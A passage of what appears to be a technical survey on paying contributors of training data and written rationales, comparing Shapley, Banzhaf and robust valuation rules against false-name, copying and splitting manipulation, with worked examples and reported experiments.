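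In the game that needs everybody, Ana and Ben must also earn 30 together, and so must each other pair. The three pairs' pay adds up to 90, which counts each person twice, so the three people earn 45 altogether. This contradicts budget balance, which requires 60. The raw Banzhaf value does pay out 45 in this game, 15 to each person.

The proof needs every pair to be able to collude, so the conflict might be avoidable if some pairs can't. Van den Brink shows that it disappears when a network without loops governs who can cooperate, and Cho and Ju find the same when such a network limits who can collude. The compatible rules include hierarchical ones, in which the payer picks one person as the root of the network and pays each person the value of their branch minus the values of the separate branches below it. A strict chain of command might form a network without loops, but a group of annotators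 who can all message one another doesn't.

Another option is to pay null players. In *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality of Solutions for Cooperative TU-Games*, an earlier version of the work, van den Brink (2009) points out that equal division, which pays everyone v(N)/n, is both budget-balanced and collusion-neutral. If payments must also be linear in v, the only rules left divide the total by fixed weights unrelated to anyone's work.

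Equal division also shows why collusion neutrality doesn't make a rule false-name-proof. Collusion neutrality compares payments to the same list of players before and after an agreement, but opening an account adds a player. If Ana, Ben and Dan share 60 points equally, each earns 20. If Ana opens a second account, even an empty one, each of the four accounts earns 15 and she collects 30. Collusion neutrality also forbids a rule from cutting the pay of people who make an agreement, while a false-name-proof rule may cut the pay of someone who uses extra names.

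### Stopping splits while allowing mergers

Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, study budget-balanced, anonymous rules for games in which the number of players can change. A rule is anonymous if pay depends on a player's role in the game and not on their name. A rule is splitting-proof if no player can gain by dividing into several, and merging-proof if no group can gain by becoming one player. They prove that no budget-balanced, anonymous rule is both.

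Their counterexample has three players. Players 1 and 2 are worth 1 each alone and 4 together. Player 3 is worth 2 alone and 3 with either of the others, and all three together are worth 6. If a rule is both splitting-proof and merging-proof, a merger can't change anyone's joint pay. If players 1 and 2 merge, the result is identical to a game in which two of three equal players have merged, so the merged player must get two thirds of the 6, which is 2 each for players 1 and 2. If players 2 and 3 merge instead, the result is identical to a game in which three of four equal players have merged, so the merged player must get three quarters of the 6, or 4.5. That leaves player 1 with 1.5, which contradicts the 2 from the first merger.

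A payment rule can protect against splitting alone. The crudest one pays the whole value to the person whose submission is worth most by itself. Splitting doesn't help because no part of a submission is worth more than the whole, but everyone else is paid nothing.

Knudsen and Østerdal also give a less harsh rule for games with increasing returns, where a submission never adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one and every submission is worth something alone. The payer ranks contributors by leave-one-out credit, lowest first, and pays each one what they add to those already counted, averaging over the possible orders when contributors tie. Suppose Ana's and Dan's submissions are worth 10 each alone and 60 together. They tie, so each earns the average of 10 and 50, which is 30. Ana then splits hers into two parts, which are worth 1 each alone and 10 together. Either part combined with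 Dan's submission is worth 12. Each part has a leave-one-out credit of 48, against 50 for Dan's submission, so her parts go first. Ana now earns 10 in total instead of 30, and Dan earns 50.

This rule always pays a group at least what its members' combined work would be worth without anyone else's. However, it encourages contributors to pool their work under one name. The guarantee also covers only work that doesn't overlap, so it doesn't help when ten annotators have explained the same popular flaw.

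### Paying for findings instead of accounts

The rules so far calculate pay by account. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) proposes breaking each account's contribution into skills and defining v on sets of skills. For rationales, a skill would be a separate finding or argument. Contributors can spread their skills over several names, pool them with other people's under one name, or hide some of them. They can't claim a skill they lack, because the payer would find out when trying to use it, and no two names can declare the same skill.

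In the paper's main example, which has the form Burnat and Davidson later used for data, Ana splits her reasoning into two indispensable parts and Dan supplies the evidence. Any rule that balances the budget and pays interchangeable accounts equally must pay Ana more under two names than under one, so no such rule is false-name-proof.

Yokoo and colleagues then calculate pay for each skill and give contributors the sum for the skills they hold. Each of the three indispensable skills has a Shapley value of 20 points, so Dan earns 20 and Ana earns 40, which she could previously get only by cheating. These amounts don't depend on how many names they use, because neither false names nor pooling can change the list of skills.

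Hiding skills can still raise a contributor's payoff. Suppose Ana has an argument that is worth nothing without evidence, and Dan has two pieces of evidence. With one or both pieces, the argument is worth 60 points. The Shapley value gives the argument 40 and each piece of evidence 10, so Dan earns 20. If he hides one piece, the argument and the remaining piece are both necessary, so Ana and Dan earn 30 each.

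The anonymity-proof core is meant to remove this incentive. A division of v(S) among the skills in S belongs to the core if every group of skills receives at least what that group is worth alone. A rule in the anonymity-proof core chooses such a division for every set of skills that people might declare, pays each person the total for their skills, and never pays anyone more for declaring fewer. In the example, such a rule can give all 60 points to Ana's argument whenever somebody supplies evidence. Dan then earns nothing whether he declares one piece or two, so he has no reason to hide evidence, but he also has little reason to look for it.

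Often no such rule exists. If any two of three skills are enough to produce 60 points, every pair must receive at least 60. The three skills must then receive at least 90 in total, but the payer has only 60. The same problem arises with two overlapping findings. If either one alone fixes a flaw worth 60, each must receive 60. The anonymity-proof core is therefore empty whenever two possible skills are substitutes. Yokoo and colleagues prove that it can also be empty when every set of skills has a core division, because no choice of divisions removes the incentive to hide skills. This requires at least four skills. Increasing returns guarantee that the anonymity-proof core is not empty. A weaker version, the least anonymity-proof core, always exists because it allows some groups to receive less than they are worth alone.

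Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, developed a simpler rule that always exists. Let T be the set of all skills that anyone could have. The payer first computes the Shapley value φₛ(T) of each skill s, as though people had declared every skill in T. When contributors declare a smaller set S, the payment for s is

$$\pi_s(S)=v(S)\,\frac{\phi_s(T)}{\sum_{t\in S}\phi_t(T)}.$$

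The Shapley values from the full set of skills become fixed weights for dividing the value of the declared skills. In the example with two pieces of evidence, the weights are 40 for Ana's skill and 10 for each of Dan's. Dan earns 20 if he declares both pieces. If he hides one, he and Ana divide the 60 points in the ratio 10 to 40, so he earns 12. Hiding can't help in any game where extra skills never reduce v, because it can't raise v(S) or the hider's share of it.

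In return, the payer sometimes pays for work that adds nothing. Ohta and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any budget-balanced rule that withstands false names, collusion and hiding. Suppose there are four possible skills, a, b, c and d, with equal weight, and a set of skills is worth 60 points if it contains both a and b or both c and d. If people declare only a, b and d, then d adds nothing because c is missing, but its owner still receives 20 points.

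Calculating the anonymity-proof Shapley value is no harder than calculating the ordinary Shapley value once, since the payer needs to store only one weight per skill. Computing a rule in the anonymity-proof core requires solving for roughly n·2ⁿ unknowns, or about 21 million for twenty skills. In simulations with 3 to 12 skills and randomly generated values, payments under the anonymity-proof Shapley value differed from ordinary Shapley payments by about 0.1 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

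For human feedback, T is the larger difficulty because the payer has to list every possible finding and value their combinations before knowing what people will submit. Developers hire contributors partly to discover flaws that nobody has listed. The method would better suit a review against a fixed checklist, but the payer would still have to recognise a reworded copy as the same finding, because the model assumes there are no duplicates.

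### Leave-one-out pay and auctions

Leave-one-out credit also appears in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction. Bidders state how much they would pay for each combination of goods, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value. Each winner then pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value the other bidders receive. An honest winner's profit therefore equals their leave-one-out credit, which is the total value with them minus the total without them.

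Marginal-contribution pay gives people who use one name a good incentive. Ana can't change the total calculated without her, so she gains a point whenever she raises the overall total by a point. Her best strategy is therefore to bid honestly.

False names undermine the VCG auction in the same way that they undermine leave-one-out pay. Suppose two goods are for sale, and Ana values them at 40 each. A rival offers 70 for the pair but has no use for one alone. If Ana bids under her own name, she wins both goods, pays 70 and makes a profit of 10. If she enters as two bidders who each offer 40 for one good, removing either account would leave the rival's 70 as the best total. Each account then makes a profit of 10, and Ana pays 60 in total. If she exaggerates and each account bids 70 for one good, either bid alone matches the rival's, so neither account causes the others any loss and Ana gets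 both goods free.

Yokoo and colleagues note that auction researchers have designed protocols that withstand false names. A developer who uses leave-one-out pay for rationales can lose more than an auctioneer in a VCG auction, because the auctioneer can lose only revenue, while the developer's bill grows with each indispensable part.

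## Data markets: selling the same data more than once

A data seller can copy a file for free and upload it again under another name, so designers of data markets have long had to deal with replication. Most of their research concerns columns of numbers and labelled images, which are easier to compare than written rationales. But a developer might use the same payment formulas for rationales, and would have the same difficulty telling a copy from an honest coincidence.

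Agarwal and colleagues describe a market in which shops sell counts of passers-by and logistics companies buy forecasts of demand. A buyer posts a prediction task and bids a price for each gain in accuracy. The market trains a model on the sellers' data, gives the buyer only the predictions, charges for the improvement and divides the revenue among the sellers. A seller can earn more by copying her data, for the same reason that Ana could. Under the Shapley value, a seller with one identical rival raises her share of the revenue from 1/2 to 2/3 by uploading one extra copy.

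Agarwal and colleagues call a payment rule robust to replication if copying can't raise a seller's total pay by more than a small amount ε. If ψ(m) is what seller m earns with one submission, and ψ⁺ gives the pay for each submission after she adds the copies m₁, m₂ and so on, the requirement is

$$\psi^+(m)+\sum_i\psi^+(m_i)\le\psi(m)+\varepsilon.$$

The allowance ε accounts for the error from estimating Shapley values with a random sample of arrival orders. The definition doesn't cover splitting, and it allows a seller to reduce other people's pay by copying.

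### A penalty for similarity

The remedy that Agarwal and colleagues propose is to reduce a submission's Shapley value φ according to how closely it resembles the others:

$$\psi(m)=\phi_m\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_{j\ne m}\mathrm{sim}(X_m,X_j)\Bigr).$$

X is the submitted data, and sim is a similarity measure, such as cosine similarity, that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 only for identical data. λ sets the severity of the penalty. Agarwal and colleagues prove that λ = ln 2 is enough for robustness, provided copies don't change the model's accuracy. At that setting, each identical submission elsewhere in the pool halves a submission's pay.

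Suppose Ana and Dan explain the same 60-point flaw in the same words. The penalty cuts each person's pay from 30 points to 15. If Ana submits a second copy, each of the three submissions is identical to two others, so the penalty cuts its Shapley value from 20 to 5. Ana's total falls to 10 and Dan's to 5, so Ana no longer gains by copying. But even when both are honest, the penalty leaves 30 of the 60 points unpaid. With λ = 1, which Agarwal and colleagues use in their illustration, about 63 per cent of the revenue goes unpaid before anybody cheats. The payer can't fix this by scaling the payments back up to total 60, because Ana would then get 40 points for submitting twice.

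The penalty also reduces pay for work that overlaps only on the surface. Suppose Ana and Ben report unrelated flaws worth 60 and 40 points, but quote the same conversation, so their rationales have a similarity of 0.5. The penalty multiplies both payments by about 0.71, so Ana gets 42.43 points, Ben gets 28.28, and 29.29 of the 100 points go unpaid.

A gentler penalty of this type wouldn't work. Let f(x) be the factor that multiplies the pay of a submission whose similarities to the others add up to x. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the penalty is robust if and only if, for every number c of extra copies,

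$$(c+1)\,f(x+c)\le f(x).$$

Setting c to 1 shows that each further identical submission must at least halve the factor. If f is 1 for a submission that resembles no other, no robust penalty can give identical honest submissions a larger factor than they get with λ = ln 2.

Rewording is a more serious problem for written rationales. Suppose Ana writes two versions of her rationale and Dan writes one, and the similarity between any two of the three is only 0.3. Ana and Dan would each earn 24.37 points if both wrote one version, but Ana earns 26.39 by writing two, so replication is profitable again. In this game, a second version increases Ana's pay whenever the similarity is below about 0.415. The payer therefore needs a similarity measure that stays high when an argument is reworded, and methods that group near-duplicates before paying need one too.

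### Charging every copy an entry fee

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) proposes a market in which everyone who sells data must also buy the resulting model. Its example is a group of hospitals that pool patient data to build a better diagnostic tool. Each participant provides training data and a test that describes what it wants the model to do, and pays for the improvement over the model it could have built alone. Anyone who enters under a second name has to pay again.

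They also change the value function. If G(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the data of the parties in S, and all parties share one test, the value of S is

$$v(S)=G(S)+\sum_{j\in S}\bigl[G(S)-G(\{j\})\bigr].$$

The sum is the members' total gain from one another's data. Each party j pays the market its own gain, G(N) − G({j}), and the market divides the money among the parties in proportion to their Shapley values under v.

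Suppose Ana's data and Ben's data each produce a model worth 30 points alone, and together they produce one worth 80. Each gains 50 points from the other's data and pays 50 for it. They split the 100 points equally, so each gets back what they paid. If Ana enters twice with the same data, she pays 100, Ben pays 50, and the market has 150 points to divide. Ben's Shapley share is now 55 per cent, and each of Ana's accounts gets 22.5 per cent. Ana gets back 67.4 of the 100 points she paid, so adding the second account loses her 32.6 points.

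Ohrimenko and colleagues prove that their market is robust when the parties' data are complements, meaning that new data adds at least as much value to a larger collection as to a smaller one. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. It fits hospitals with different kinds of patients better than annotators who have all noticed the same flaw.

The proof also assumes that copies don't change the model, which Ohrimenko and colleagues tested on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ten parties each held 1,000 images of a single digit, and one party added up to 50 copies of its data. Accuracy on 10,000 test images fell only slightly for both logistic regression and a small neural network. Logistic regression at first got better at recognising zeros when the party with the zeros copied its data, but it got slightly worse at recognising fours when the party with the fours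 did so. The assumption is therefore a reasonable approximation for these simple classifiers, but the experiment doesn't show that it holds for a language model tuned on repeated rationales.

The payment experiment had two parties and a test on the digits 0, 2 and 8. The honest party held zeros and eights, while the other held twos and eights and opened up to four extra accounts with the same images. When accuracy alone was the value function, each copy raised the replicating party's combined Shapley value and lowered the honest party's. With the new value function, the honest party's Shapley value stayed equal to the combined value of all the replicating party's accounts. Since each extra account also has to pay for its own improvement, an equal share would leave the replicating party worse off overall.

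Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, object that requiring every seller to have its own prediction task is impractical. The objection is even stronger for human feedback. Companies building similar assistants might pool their rationales on these terms, but a paid annotator usually has no use for the finished model and won't pay to take part.

### Choosing weights that don't reward copies

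Han and colleagues keep accuracy as the value function and ask which semivalues make replication unprofitable. They assume that returns diminish and that a copy adds nothing to a set that already contains the original. Let z_c be the average amount that Ana's submission adds to a set of c other people's submissions. Diminishing returns imply that z₀ is at least as large as z₁, z₁ at least as large as z₂, and so on. If there are n contributors and Ana submits under k names, her total pay is

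$$\sum_{c=0}^{n-1}\alpha_c(k)\,z_c,\qquad \alpha_c(k)=k\binom{n-1}{c}w_c,$$

where w_c is the semivalue's weight on a set of size c when the pool holds n + k − 1 submissions. Copying doesn't change the averages z_c, because each of Ana's submissions adds value only to sets that contain none of her others. It changes only the weights α_c(k). Han and colleagues prove that a semivalue is robust to replication if and only if, for every k and every p from 0 to n − 1,

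$$\sum_{c=0}^{p}\alpha_c(k)\le\sum_{c=0}^{p}\alpha_c(1).$$

In other words, copying must never increase the total weight on the smallest sets, where Ana's work adds the most.

The table applies this to three contributors, with averages of 30, 20 and 10 points. Han and colleagues use a smaller version of the same example to compare one name with two. The weights are for sets of zero, one and two other people's submissions.

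| Ana's names | Shapley | Raw Banzhaf | Robust Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3: 20 points | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4: 20 points | 1/6, 1/3, 1/3: 15 points |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6: 23.3 points | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4: 20 points | 1/6, 1/3, 1/6: 13.3 points |
| 3 | 3/5, 3/10, 1/10: 25 points | 3/16, 3/8, 3/16: 15 points | 1/10, 1/5, 1/10: 8 points |

As Ana adds copies under the Shapley value, one of them becomes more likely to arrive before anybody else's work, so the weight shifts towards the empty set and her pay rises towards the 30 points that her submission is worth alone. Under the Banzhaf value, each of her accounts earns something only when all her other accounts are absent, and each of those is absent half the time. A second account therefore halves what each one earns, which leaves her total pay unchanged. Leave-one-out credit also meets the condition, because a single exact copy reduces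 it to zero.

Han and colleagues used their condition to build a modified Shapley value, the Robust Shapley value. The ordinary Shapley value gives its largest weights to individual sets that are very small or very large. The robust version keeps the ordinary weights for sets of at least (n − 1)/2 submissions, rounded down, and gives every smaller set the same weight as a set of that middle size. This removes the extra reward for arriving early that makes copying profitable.

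The new rule keeps symmetry, zero pay for submissions that never add anything, and linearity, which includes the additivity that Shapley required. It drops budget balance. When extra submissions never lower v, its payments can't add up to more than the total value, but they can add up to much less.

Some of the shortfall comes out of the pay of people whose work overlaps with nobody else's. Because the reduced weights no longer add up to 1, Ben earns only 33.3 points for an unrelated 40-point finding in a pool of three submissions, 28.1 in a pool of ten, and about 20 in a very large pool. Under the raw Banzhaf value, he earns the full 40 in every case, so it is the better choice for a payer who mainly wants to reward unusual findings.

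Han and colleagues also consider copies with small changes, which are closer to reworded rationales. If the altered copies add as much as exact copies to sets of other people's work, and at most ε points to any set that already contains one of them, a manipulator using k names can earn at most kε more than with exact copies. In the game where Ana and Dan explain the same flaw, three exact copies reduce Ana's raw Banzhaf pay from 30 to 22.5. If ε is one point, rewording the copies can raise her pay to at most 25.5. This protection works through the copies' effect on v, so unlike the similarity penalty, it doesn't depend on recognising that two texts resemble each other.

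To test the theory, Han and colleagues trained neural networks on three datasets, one describing forest terrain and two containing small photographs. In each test, several honest parties held part of the data, and another party added copies of its own data. As the theory assumes, a party's data added less to larger groups on average, and a copy added almost nothing when the group was so large that it had to contain another copy. The replicating party's share of all payments grew under the Shapley value in every setting, while Han and colleagues found the Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values to be robust to replication. Leave-one-out credit varied with the randomness of training because it relies on a single comparison.

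These results are encouraging for annotators whose rationales overlap, but each party in the experiments held at least a thousand examples, and the effect of a single rationale would be much harder to measure. The theorem also covers only substitutes, so it does not protect against splitting work into complementary parts.

### Measuring variety, or ignoring correlation

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation*, value a dataset by how varied it is, so the payer doesn't need a test set. Each example is a row of numbers in a matrix X, and the volume of the dataset is the square root of the determinant of XᵀX. Rows that point in many different directions produce a large volume. Plain volume is easy to inflate by copying rows. In a dataset with two columns, including each row four times instead of once makes the volume four times as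 large.

The robust version divides the data space into small cubes, replaces the rows in each cube with one summary, such as their average, and limits the extra credit for having many rows in one cube. A suitable setting keeps the gain from copying to about 10 per cent. Wider cubes also catch noisier copies, but they can merge honest examples that differ in important ways. The correction can also lower the value of an honest dataset that contains similar points.

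The method protects against a seller who pads one dataset with repeated rows, but not against one who opens extra accounts. Xu and colleagues divide payments among sellers using the Shapley value with robust volume as v, so a second account is as profitable as before even if its copy adds no volume. Burnat and Davidson note that volume-based valuation doesn't address splitting or paraphrasing either. It also ignores labels, which *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark of valuation methods, cites as a common reason for its poor performance. A payer who applied it to rationales could reward unusual wording whether or not the criticism was correct.

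Falconer and colleagues also want to protect the other sellers. They call a market weakly robust if copying can't raise the copier's pay, and strictly robust if copying leaves pay unchanged. The similarity penalty and the Banzhaf value are only weakly robust, so a spiteful seller can still use copies to reduce a rival's income.

In Falconer and colleagues' market, each seller supplies a feature, a column of numbers such as the recent output of a nearby wind farm, and a linear regression gives each feature a weight. To value some of the features without the others, the market has to fill in the missing ones. The usual method predicts them from the features that are present, so a copy earns credit for the information it shares with the original. Falconer and colleagues instead fill them in from their overall distribution, ignoring their correlation with the features that are present, so a feature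 earns credit only through its own weight in the model. A copy with added noise contains no information that the original lacks, so the regression gives it a weight of zero and everybody's pay stays the same.

The proof relies on the noise to distinguish the copy from the original. Estimates also become unstable when features are strongly correlated and the sample is small. This remedy has no direct equivalent for rationales used to tune a language model, because each rationale doesn't have its own weight for the payer to inspect.

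### Two reviewers with the same correct rationale

Suppose again that Ana and Dan, both honest, independently write the same correct explanation of a 60-point flaw. The table shows their pay under each rule, their pay if Ana submits hers twice, and the total paid if ten honest reviewers each submit that explanation once.

| Rule | Ana and Dan submit once each | Ana submits twice | Ten reviewers, total paid |
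|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 30 and 30 | 40 and 20 | 60 |
| Similarity penalty, λ = ln 2 | 15 and 15 | 10 and 5 | 0.12 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 30 and 30 | 30 and 15 | 1.17 |
| Robust Shapley | 30 and 30 | 20 and 10 | 0.48 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Shapley with robust volume, if copies add no volume | 30 and 30 | 40 and 20 | 60 |

In the market that Ohrimenko and colleagues propose, no one would pay or earn anything in any of these cases, because Ana and Dan have the same data and neither can improve the other's model.

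The Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values look almost ideal for two reviewers, since they pay out the full 60 points and still discourage copying. A problem arises with a third honest reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues use this case to prove that no symmetric rule for anonymous sellers can be both robust to copying and budget-balanced. If three different people submit the same data, a symmetric, balanced rule must pay each a third. If there were only two sellers and one uploaded a copy, the payer would see the same three submissions, so that seller would collect two thirds instead of half.

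The same reasoning puts a limit on what honest reviewers can earn. Let pₙ be the pay for each of n identical submissions. If a second account must never be profitable, 2pₙ₊₁ can't exceed pₙ. A sole discoverer earns at most 60, so each of two reviewers can earn at most 30, each of three at most 15, and in general

$$p_n\le\frac{60}{2^{\,n-1}}.$$

The raw Banzhaf value pays exactly this amount, so in this game no anonymous rule that fully removes the profit from copying can pay honest reviewers more. Even so, ten of them would share 1.17 points, about a fiftieth of what one reviewer would have earned alone. An annotator who expects many others to report a flaw would have almost no financial reason to explain it, and if everyone reasons this way, the developer may not hear about it.

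A payer that knows more than the content of the submissions can avoid this limit. It could use the order in which the data appeared. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) does this after finding that the ordinary Shapley value rewards exact copies at the expense of the original data. Using the order protects an original from later copies, but Dan could lose his pay if he submitted his own work an hour after Ana. The payer could also find out who owns each account. If it knew that two of the three submissions were Ana's, it could treat them as one and pay her and Dan 30 points each.

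## False accounts in data attribution: paying clusters instead of accounts

A payer who calculates pay by account lets contributors choose the number of players in the game. In the small games above, Ana profited from using several accounts when every part of her work was indispensable. Ordinary training data is easier to exploit, because its owner can gain by spreading it over several accounts even if no example is indispensable or duplicated.

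### The shell company attack

Payers often treat each supplier's dataset as one player when they calculate Shapley values, because valuing a few datasets takes far fewer training runs than valuing every example. A supplier can then register several companies and give each one part of the data, which Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call a shell company attack in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*.

Lee and colleagues simulated the attack with two suppliers who each held 100 data points. Every point belonged to one of two classes, and v was the accuracy of a simple classifier on 200 test points. The first supplier kept one account, while the second divided its points evenly among two, three and then four accounts. The first supplier's Shapley value fell as the second added accounts, although the 200 training points stayed the same. Repeated runs gave the same trend, but the simulation is only an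 illustration and has no error bars.

A smaller example shows where the extra money comes from. Suppose Ana and Dan each supply two examples of the same flaw. The first example the model sees is worth 32 points, the next 16, then 8 and 4, for a total of 60. If they use one account each, Ana and Dan each earn 30. If Ana puts her examples in separate accounts, Dan's pair is equally likely to arrive first, second or last among the three accounts. It adds 48, 24 or 12 points, so Dan earns 28 on average and Ana's accounts collect the other 32. Dan loses 2 points because the split creates a middle position, where his pair adds 24, less than the 30 it averages across first and last.

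Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises a supplier's expected pay if all the data comes from the same distribution and

$$d_s-d_{s+1}>d_{s+1}-d_{s+2}$$

for every s, where d_s is the average amount that one more example adds to a set of s examples. For a learning curve that levels off, this means that the value of the next example keeps falling, but by less each time. In Ana's game it falls by 16, then 8, then 4. If the four examples were worth 24, 18, 12 and 6 points, it would fall by 6 each time and splitting would gain her nothing. The condition can also hold when returns accelerate. With examples worth 4, 8, 16 and 32 points, Ana again raises her pay from 30 to 32, as duality requires.

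Model performance often levels off in this way as more data of the same kind comes in, so the attack needs very little planning. In the copying games, Ana had to guess what other people would submit, but a firm that sells thousands of similar comparisons could open extra accounts without knowing anything about its rivals.

### Paying by example

To prevent the attack, Lee and colleagues add a fifth condition to the four that define the Shapley value. Faithfulness requires a group's pay to stay the same however the payer divides the rest of the data into groups. Only one rule meets all five conditions. The payer calculates the Shapley value φᵢ of each example as if it had its own account, then pays each group S the sum for its examples:

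$$\mathrm{FGSV}(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i.$$

This is the Faithful Group Shapley Value. In the game above, each of the four examples earns 15 points, so Ana gets 30 whether she uses one account or two.

No other rule meets all the conditions. Suppose the payer breaks Ana's account into single examples. Everyone else's pay and the total must stay the same, so Ana's examples together earn what her account earned. If the payer then breaks up all the other accounts too, by faithfulness the pay of Ana's examples still doesn't change. Every player is now a single example, and the four original conditions give each one its Shapley value.

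Lee and colleagues tried the rule on an image generator that they trained on 30 logos from each of four brands. They then split Google's logos into two accounts, one with 20 images and one with 10, and did the same with Sprite's. When each account counted as one player, the split raised both brands' shares of the royalties. For images made with the prompt "A logo by Vodafone", Google and Sprite each received a larger share than Vodafone. Under the faithful rule, the shares stayed stable. The evidence is thin because the published figures come from a single experiment, and each sample in the calculation took nearly 30 hours on the available hardware.

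The choice of groups can change the ranking even when nobody is cheating. In a second test, Lee and colleagues grouped the records of 442 people with diabetes in seven ways, by sex, age and body mass index. Under the ordinary group calculation, young, middle-aged and old patients each ranked as the most valuable age group in at least one of the seven groupings, while the faithful rule always ranked young patients first.

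The rule assumes that the list of examples is fixed and only the accounts change. It resembles the pay-by-skill method of Yokoo and colleagues and has a similar weakness. An extra copy and each part of a divided rationale all count as new examples, so both of Ana's earlier manipulations can still raise her pay from 30 points to 40. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates beforehand but leave a general defence against copying as an open problem. An image is an obvious unit to pay for, but a rationale is less so because its author decides where one reason ends and the next begins.

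### Grouping submissions into clusters

Burnat and Davidson ask how a payer should form the units. They begin with an impossibility theorem about games in which extra submissions never reduce v. No rule can pay every account its exact Shapley value in all such games and also stop contributors from profiting by using extra names. The proof is the earlier game in which Ana gains by splitting reasoning that needs Dan's evidence. One profitable split is enough because requiring exact Shapley values determines every payment. A payer could still avoid the conflict by calculating Shapley values for something other than accounts.

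The proposed alternative, the quotient semivalue, treats submissions as one player when they appear to be versions of the same thing. The payer first chooses a unit to compare, such as an example, a document or a batch, and then links every pair of units that look like the same item. The evidence could be identical files, similar content, timestamps or records of where the material came from. Linked units form a cluster. If one text matches a second and the second matches a third, all three are in the same cluster, even if the first and third look different.

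Next, the payer chooses a representative to stand in for each cluster when it calculates v. One copy is enough if the others are identical. The payer could also keep a limited number of items, or keep everything but give the cluster a fixed total weight in training. Without a representative, extra copies could still change v. If C_k is cluster k, R(C_k) its representative and U the quality of the model trained on the given material, the value of a set Q of clusters is

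$$\bar v(Q)=U\Bigl(\bigcup_{k\in Q}R(C_k)\Bigr)-U(\varnothing).$$

The payer calculates a semivalue, such as the Shapley or Banzhaf value, for each cluster in this new game. It then divides each cluster's pay among the accounts that contributed to the cluster.

A poor choice at this last step can cancel the benefit of clustering. Suppose Ana submits the same rationale from two accounts and Dan independently submits it from one. All three submissions are in one cluster worth 60 points. If the payer divides the 60 equally among accounts, Ana gets 40 and Dan gets 20, exactly as they would without clusters. In general, a contributor who uses h accounts in a cluster with g other accounts raises her share from 1/(g + 1) to h/(g + h). Dividing the money by the number of submitted items fails too, because copies add to the count. The payer can instead count only the items in the representative, if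 copying can't change that count, or divide by owner, if the payer knows who owns each account.

### Conditions for full protection

Burnat and Davidson prove that a contributor gains nothing from extra accounts if the clusters and their representatives stay the same and her accounts together receive the share of each cluster that one account would have received. This is because her pay is the sum, over all clusters, of her share of the cluster times the cluster's value, and neither factor changes, whichever semivalue the payer uses.

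In practice, some disguised copies will escape into clusters of their own. If the payer still divides the remaining clusters correctly, the contributor's extra pay in points is at most

$$L+D+2K\eta.$$

L is the value of the escaped clusters, which contain her disguised material but don't match any cluster with her honest work. D is the total change in the value of the clusters that do match. Their value could change if a reworded copy replaced the original as the representative. K is the number of clusters, and η is the largest error in estimating the value of any one of them.

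For example, suppose Ana submits ten reworded versions, each with at most a 5 per cent chance of escaping, and no cluster can add more than 20 points. The expected value of L is then at most 10 × 0.05 × 20 = 10 points.

Grouping can also distort honest pay. Burnat and Davidson show that if grouping changes the value of any set of clusters by at most Δ, each cluster's total pay is within 2Δ of what its members would have earned as one honest player. The guarantee covers only payments, and it doesn't cover how the payer divides that total among individuals. If developers train the final model on the raw submissions, duplicates can still distort the model even if nobody profits from them.

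### Testing splits and duplicates

Burnat and Davidson tested the method on artificial data from eight providers with 60 examples each. The examples belonged to four classes, and v was a simple classifier's accuracy on held-out examples. One provider cheated, either by splitting its examples among three accounts without repeating any or by putting exact or slightly altered copies in extra accounts. In these tests, the method linked whole accounts when their examples matched, so a cluster was a set of accounts that appeared to share material. The table gives the average manipulation gain over 50 random seeds.

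| Payment rule | Three-way split, no copies | Exact copies | Altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per account | 2.40 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.41 ± 0.36 | 0.35 ± 0.46 | 0.40 ± 0.47 |
| Shapley | 1.60 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Shapley, clusters based on similarity | 1.61 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Shapley, clusters based on known owners | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

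Under plain Shapley pay, the cheating provider earned 1.37 times its honest pay with a two-way split, 1.60 times with a three-way split, and 1.78 times with a four-way split. Copies earned it 1.74 times its honest pay. With eight providers, the formula for all-or-nothing games would give 1.78 times for a two-way split and 2.91 times for a four-way split, so splitting was less profitable on this data, but the profit was still large.

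Clustering by similarity removed the profit from copies. Burnat and Davidson attribute the small shortfall below 1 to estimation noise, although a standard error of only 0.01 suggests that some of the loss was real. Clustering by similarity did not help against the three-way split, because the three accounts had no examples in common. Using records of each example's source failed for the same reason. The gain from the split fell to 1.00 only when the payer knew who owned each account.

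Raw Banzhaf pay made all three manipulations unprofitable without any clustering. Its result for copies was close to the 0.75 that the earlier formula gives for three names. As in the earlier games, normalising the payments could make cheating profitable again.

The leave-one-out averages are too unstable to rely on as evidence of strong protection. Even after 50 runs, the standard errors were about as large as the averages, so the experiment can't rule out that cheating left pay unchanged. This is probably because removing one of eight accounts barely changed the classifier's accuracy, which would make the ratio of two such changes mostly noise.

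### When matching is too loose or too strict

To cluster by similarity, the payer has to decide how alike two items must be before it links them. Burnat and Davidson represent each item as a list of numbers, which for texts and images is an embedding from a trained model. They compare two lists by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

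On the artificial data, a threshold of 0.95 or higher removed the profit from altered copies, while a threshold of 0.85 left a gain of 1.25. With the three-way split, the 0.85 threshold raised the gain to 1.84, compared with 1.60 without any defence. It merged accounts of unrelated providers, and dividing the merged cluster's pay equally among its accounts favoured whoever had the most accounts. If all ten accounts end up in one cluster, a provider with three of them receives 3/10 of the money instead of the 1/8 it would receive honestly, a gain of 2.4.

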